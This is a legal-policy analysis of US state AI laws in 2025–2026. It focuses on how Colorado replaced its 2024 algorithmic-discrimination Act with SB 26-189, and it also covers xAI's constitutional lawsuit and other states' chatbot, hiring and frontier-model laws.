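Texas started with the most ambitious draft. Orrick's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) describes the January version, HB 1709, which applied to any system that was a "contributing factor" in a high-risk decision. The bill would have required reasonable care from distributors as well as developers and deployers. It would also have banned some systems, such as those that identify emotions without consent, and let individuals sue over the banned systems.

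Its sponsor, the Republican Giovanni Capriglione, replaced it with HB 149, which kept the name but little of the content. The enacted law does not require impact assessments or impose a general duty of care. It prohibits a short list of uses, including AI systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime, and social scoring by government. It also prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, disparate impact alone does not prove intent. In the CV example, the gap between men and women would therefore not prove a violation without further evidence, such as an email in which a manager asks for fewer women.

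HB 149 still gives companies reasons to keep records. The attorney general can demand information on a system's data, evaluations and safeguards, and must give companies 60 days to cure a violation. A company that finds a violation through its own review has a defence if it substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. This defence is similar to one in the 2024 Act.

California's best-known AI law of 2025, SB 53, covers catastrophic risks from AI, not decisions such as whom to hire. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models) that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and must publish how they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage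 in a single incident. The law also protects employees who report such risks.

California's privacy regulator has done more for that person. Under rules approved in September 2025 under the state's privacy act, businesses that use automated decision-making technology for a significant decision must assess the risks, notify people, give them access to information about the decision, and let them opt out or appeal. The rules apply to hiring because the privacy act also covers job applicants. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they are narrower than Colorado's 2024 Act.

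Gluck and colleagues report that 20 of the 210 bills they counted (about 9%) were "enacted", but they use the word for any bill that had passed both chambers. Governors had signed 11 of the 20. The other nine were awaiting signature in California and New York, and Newsom later vetoed at least two: AB 1064, on children's use of chatbots, and SB 7, on automated decisions at work.

### 2026

In 2026 most legislatures stopped trying to cover every important decision in one law. Brennen (2026) found in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, slightly fewer than the 121 enacted by the same date in 2025. New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which he directs, uses a broader count than the Forum. He saw a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection", but no such collapse in consumer protection generally.

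Chatbots received much of the attention. Brennen counted 14 new laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, or on similar products. Republicans controlled eight of the states that passed them and Democrats six. Most of the laws require the chatbot's operator to tell users that it is not human and to deal with risks such as self-harm. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) uses a narrower definition and counts 12 states with such laws. They include Colorado and Connecticut, as well as New York and California, which had acted in 2025.

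Some of these laws now go well beyond disclosure. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that in September Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and undergo an independent audit. New York's law, signed on 28 October, bans a dozen chatbot features for users under 18, such as claims to have emotions. Risk assessments, which legislators had found too burdensome for hiring tools, were evidently acceptable when the purpose was to protect children.

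Legislatures were also busy with health care. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says health care dominated the session, although Brennen ranks chatbots first. He counted at least six new laws that restrict health insurers' use of AI. Connecticut and Nebraska limited or regulated the use of AI to adjust prices. New York had already required companies to disclose when they use a customer's personal data to set a price, and a retail trade group is challenging that law on free-speech grounds.

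Connecticut passed a law in this narrower form. *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White) describes SB 5, which Governor Lamont signed in late May 2026, as a compromise after three years of debate. The law covers companion chatbots, whistleblowers at frontier developers, a "sandbox" in which companies can test products under lighter rules, and automated decisions in employment.

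The employer duties Byte Back lists for SB 5 are mainly disclosures. From October 2027, employers must tell applicants and employees when such technology is a substantial factor in a decision about them. Since October 2026, employers planning mass layoffs have had to tell the state whether AI influenced the decision. Existing discrimination law applies, and an employer cannot avoid liability by blaming the tool. Penalties are up to $1,000 per violation, with 60 days to cure some of them. The 400 applicants in the CV example would be told about the tool, but nobody would have to check in advance whether it disadvantaged women.

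In California, Newsom also signed SB 947 on 30 September, which prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) say in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state has such a ban. If an employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate its output and the employee must receive a notice. The law does not cover hiring. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had pushed for nine AI bills, including SB 947, and that Newsom signed seven of them.

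Virginia settled for a study. Its HB 797 asks a legislative commission to examine whether independent organisations could verify AI systems.

### Did Colorado become a model?

Legislators in other states used Colorado's law as a model for bills, but none of those bills appears among the signed laws in the IAPP's chart of March 2026. The chart has 55 rows for active bills, and 19 of them, from nine states, are marked D for automated decisions. Not all of these bills copy Colorado's law, but many combine assessments, notices and appeals as it does. Of the eight signed laws in the chart, only Colorado's is marked D, and Colorado replaced that law two months later.

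Bills of this type did poorly in 2025. Gluck and colleagues list five that passed at least one chamber: Virginia's HB 2094, Connecticut's SB 2, New York's S 1169, and California's AB 1018 and SB 420. Nineteen others did not get past introduction. Neither California bill appears to have become law before the two-year session closed in 2026. New York's bill is stricter than Colorado's was because it would ban high-risk systems that discriminate or have not passed an independent audit. According to Engine, the Senate passed it again in 2026 and sent it to the Assembly in June. It does not appear to have become law.

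Parts of the Colorado Act did spread to other states. Gluck and colleagues found its concepts of "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions" in Republican-sponsored laws that Utah and Montana enacted in 2025, and in Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas laws on government use of AI. Montana's law requires a risk management policy, but only for AI that controls critical infrastructure. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces laws including one that requires developers of clinical decision tools to take reasonable steps against known or predictable bias. This requirement resembles Colorado's duty of care but applies to only one industry.

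California's SB 53 has been a much more successful model. New York's governor signed a frontier-model law on condition that legislators amend it to be nearly identical to California's. Illinois then passed SB 315, which adds yearly third-party audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three states' laws as enacted by October 2026. These laws apply only to a handful of very large developers, two of which, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the Illinois bill. Colorado's law would have applied to thousands of employers, lenders and landlords, many of whom had never thought of themselves as AI companies.

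## Why did Colorado replace its law before it took effect?

Governor Polis signed the 2024 Act but wanted it changed, and for two years its sponsors and the technology industry could not agree on how. By spring 2026 legislators had to pass a narrower law, delay the Act again or let it take effect unchanged. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, joined by the federal Justice Department, added pressure in the last weeks, but by then Polis had published the outline of a replacement.

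### Two years of attempted repairs

When Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024, he issued a statement expressing reservations. He wrote that discrimination law mostly targets intent, whereas this bill regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. He urged legislators to revise it before February 2026. A month later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Act's main sponsor, promised in an open letter to revise it. They wanted to focus the law on the riskiest systems, spare small companies, and rely more on investigations after the fact than on disclosure in advance.

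A task force set up by the legislature reported in February 2025. Its members agreed on a few minor changes but remained firmly divided on others, including the duty of care. In late April Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318, which would have removed that duty and postponed the Act. He dropped the bill a week later for lack of agreement.

Polis called a special session in August 2025, mainly to close a budget gap, and legislators tried again. The talks broke down over how far developers should answer for discrimination by their customers. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, legislators could agree only to delay the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

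In March 2026 Polis released a framework that replaced bias audits and detailed risk-reduction plans with transparency notices. His office said industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). With two weeks of the session left, nobody had introduced a bill. Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, with co-sponsors from both parties. It passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

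### The objections and the replies

Companies complained that they could not tell which tools were a "substantial factor" in a decision. Consumer advocates wanted a broad test because an employer could evade a narrow one by having someone approve each of the software's choices. Both concerns were reasonable, and the new law does not resolve the problem. It replaces "substantial factor" with "materially influence", which is hardly clearer, and leaves the details to the attorney general.

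The objection about cost was strongest for companies that only buy AI tools, because they would have had to write policies and yearly assessments for products they had not built and could not inspect. The Act's defenders could point to the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees and to the developer's duty to supply the necessary information. They also argued that the companies that sell and use the software must test it because a rejected applicant cannot. This argument supports having someone test each tool, but it is a weaker reason to make every customer repeat the work each year.

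Polis objected to the duty of care because it covered unintended discrimination. But civil rights law already covers unintended discrimination in employment, and the Act applied only to "unlawful" impact. The Act's supporters could therefore describe the duty as a requirement to take precautions against something already illegal. Some of them thought the duty was too weak, because a company that completed the required paperwork was presumed to have used reasonable care.

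### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. Its six constitutional claims fall into four groups:

- **Free speech.** xAI regards building a model as an "expressive act", and argues that the Act would force it to change its training data and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to suit the state's views, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. In its complaint, xAI (2026) calls the Act "decidedly not an anti-discrimination law".
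- **Vagueness.** The company says the Act failed to define essential terms adequately, including "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination", as Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* reports. The Act did define the first two, though with some vague words.
- **Interstate commerce.** xAI says that Colorado was regulating companies in other states.
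- **Equal protection.** xAI says that by excluding the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, the Act approved one kind of discrimination while penalising others.

Colorado has not yet answered these claims in court, as the judge suspended all deadlines before its answer was due on 12 June. On free speech, the state could reply that the Act regulated decisions about jobs and loans, not what a chatbot says about politics. On equal protection, it could point out that the exclusion only kept such uses outside this Act. An employer that favoured one sex in hiring would still have been liable under Title VII.

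The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. It objects to the diversity exclusion and to requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact (Justice Department, 2026). The department argues in its complaint that AI outputs "inevitably include disparities", so companies that fear liability will adjust their systems until the disparities disappear (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*).

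The argument is partly persuasive, because the employer in the CV example could have closed the gap between men and women most quickly by adding points to every woman's score. But Title VII has prohibited adjusting test scores by sex since 1991, and the Act did not require equal selection rates. The employer could instead have stopped the tool from penalising career breaks for both men and women.

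No court has ruled on any of this. On 27 April a magistrate judge temporarily barred Weiser from enforcing the Act, but did so at the parties' joint request and without finding that the Act was unconstitutional.

### How much did federal pressure matter?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to form an AI litigation task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump cited Colorado's law as an example, saying it might force AI models to produce false results.

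The intervention fits that policy closely, and a senior official repeated the phrase about "false results" in the announcement. It was the first time the department had joined a case against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). But the announcement mentions neither the order nor the task force, and quotes the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions. The department did not need the order to join the case, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets it join equal protection cases that the US attorney general certifies as important. The task force may have worked on the suit, but the docket does not show it.

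Federal pressure probably did not decide the outcome in Colorado. Polis had wanted a narrower law since 2024, and his framework preceded the suit. The 27 April order also covers any law replacing the Act that session, so the parties evidently thought a replacement was possible. The suit may still have helped by giving legislators who disliked the compromise a reason to fear something worse. The threat to broadband money may have had a similar effect, though no direct evidence of either effect is known.

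The federal campaign against state AI laws continued after the repeal. A Trump administration proposal of July 2026 still singled out the repealed law, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). In August the Justice Department backed xAI in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The judge refused to block the Minnesota law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

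### What the new law keeps

The text of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops most of the duties to look for discrimination and keeps most of the duties to inform people:

| Duty | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment and review | Deployers, every year | None |
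| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Public statement on systems and risks | Developers and deployers | None |
| Developer's documentation | Uses, training data, limitations, testing and bias measures | Uses, categories of training data, known limitations and risks, instructions for use and human review |
| Notice before a decision | To each consumer | A prominent public notice is enough |
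| Explanation after an adverse outcome | Principal reasons, the system's role, data used | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; details of the system and data on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Records | Three years after last use | Three years after each decision |

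*Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) lists the risk programmes and annual assessments among the old law's most burdensome requirements. The new law removes them. It also has no small-business exemption, which is largely unnecessary without those requirements. It covers the same fields as the old law, except legal services.

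The explanation has become less useful. A rejected applicant will learn that software ranked her CV, but the statute no longer entitles her to the principal reasons for the decision. But the statute now properly defines human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and may not default to the system's output.

Several industries get special treatment. Hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are mostly exempt, except in their role as employers, but they must give patients a general notice. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Lenders may use the notices required by federal credit law if these also include the information Colorado requires.

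### Who is liable for discrimination?

SB 26-189 does not itself define or ban algorithmic discrimination. It relies on existing law, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and confirms that both developers and deployers may be liable under that law when a covered tool materially influences a decision. Courts must divide the fault between them. If a court found a developer 60% at fault and an employer that deployed its tool 40% at fault, the developer would ordinarily owe $60,000 of a $100,000 award and the employer $40,000. A developer is liable only when the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

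This settles the question that the August 2025 talks failed to resolve. Developers accepted some responsibility, but the law does not create new joint and several liability, which would let a claimant collect the whole sum from whichever company had more money. The law also voids contract clauses that would make customers pay for a vendor's own discrimination.

In exchange, companies lost the 2024 Act's presumption of reasonable care, and compliance with the new law is no defence to a discrimination claim.

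The attorney general remains the only enforcer, and the maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation still applies. He must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### The CV tool under the new law

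Suppose the employer in the example runs the same hiring round in 2027. The new law covers its tool because it lists ranking as a way to materially influence a decision. The employer can notify all 400 applicants with a prominent link on its application page. Within 30 days, it must send an explanation of the tool's role and the applicants' rights to the 304 people the tool did not put forward. On request, it must also identify the tool and its vendor and describe the data used, as far as the vendor has supplied the information.

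If the tool missed an applicant's degree, she can have the record corrected but cannot demand a different score. She can also ask for a person to reconsider her application. If a third of the 304 applicants asked and each review took ten minutes, the recruiter would need about 17 hours, which seems commercially reasonable for a company of 200 people.

Nobody has to compare the 60 men with the 36 women. If the employer does so and finds the gap, it does not have to tell the attorney general. The vendor must disclose known risks, but it does not have to test for bias, so a vendor that never tests may have little to disclose. The threat of a discrimination suit gives both companies a reason to check, but only if they think a rejected applicant, who sees only her own rejection, might discover the pattern.

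### The rules and the pause on enforcement

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027. His office published a draft on 11 August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. It appears not to have issued final rules by early December.

Under the October draft, a tool's output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that its reviewer independently examined substantial other information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree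 with an accurate tool. He is right, but only the company knows what its reviewer did, so it makes sense to ask the company for evidence.

The draft would also let people see their own rank or score and require companies to name the sources of their data. The Chamber wants to limit both disclosures to general categories and asks for at least twelve months to comply. The consumer group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

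Weiser's office has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replies that the promise does not bind future enforcement decisions. That matters because Weiser leaves office in January 2027.

The court's order gives companies firmer protection. It bars the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 Act or its replacement over anything that happens up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of final rules to file that request, and the docket showed no filing by mid-November. If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI can file as late as 28 January. The order's wording does not limit the protection to xAI, so an employer that ignores the new law in January could apparently never face a state penalty for doing so.

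xAI may also have to rewrite its complaint. The diversity exclusion and the duty of care are gone, and with them most of the equal protection argument. The new law does not cover a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids them. If Grok meets those conditions, xAI may find it hard to show that the new law harms it at all.
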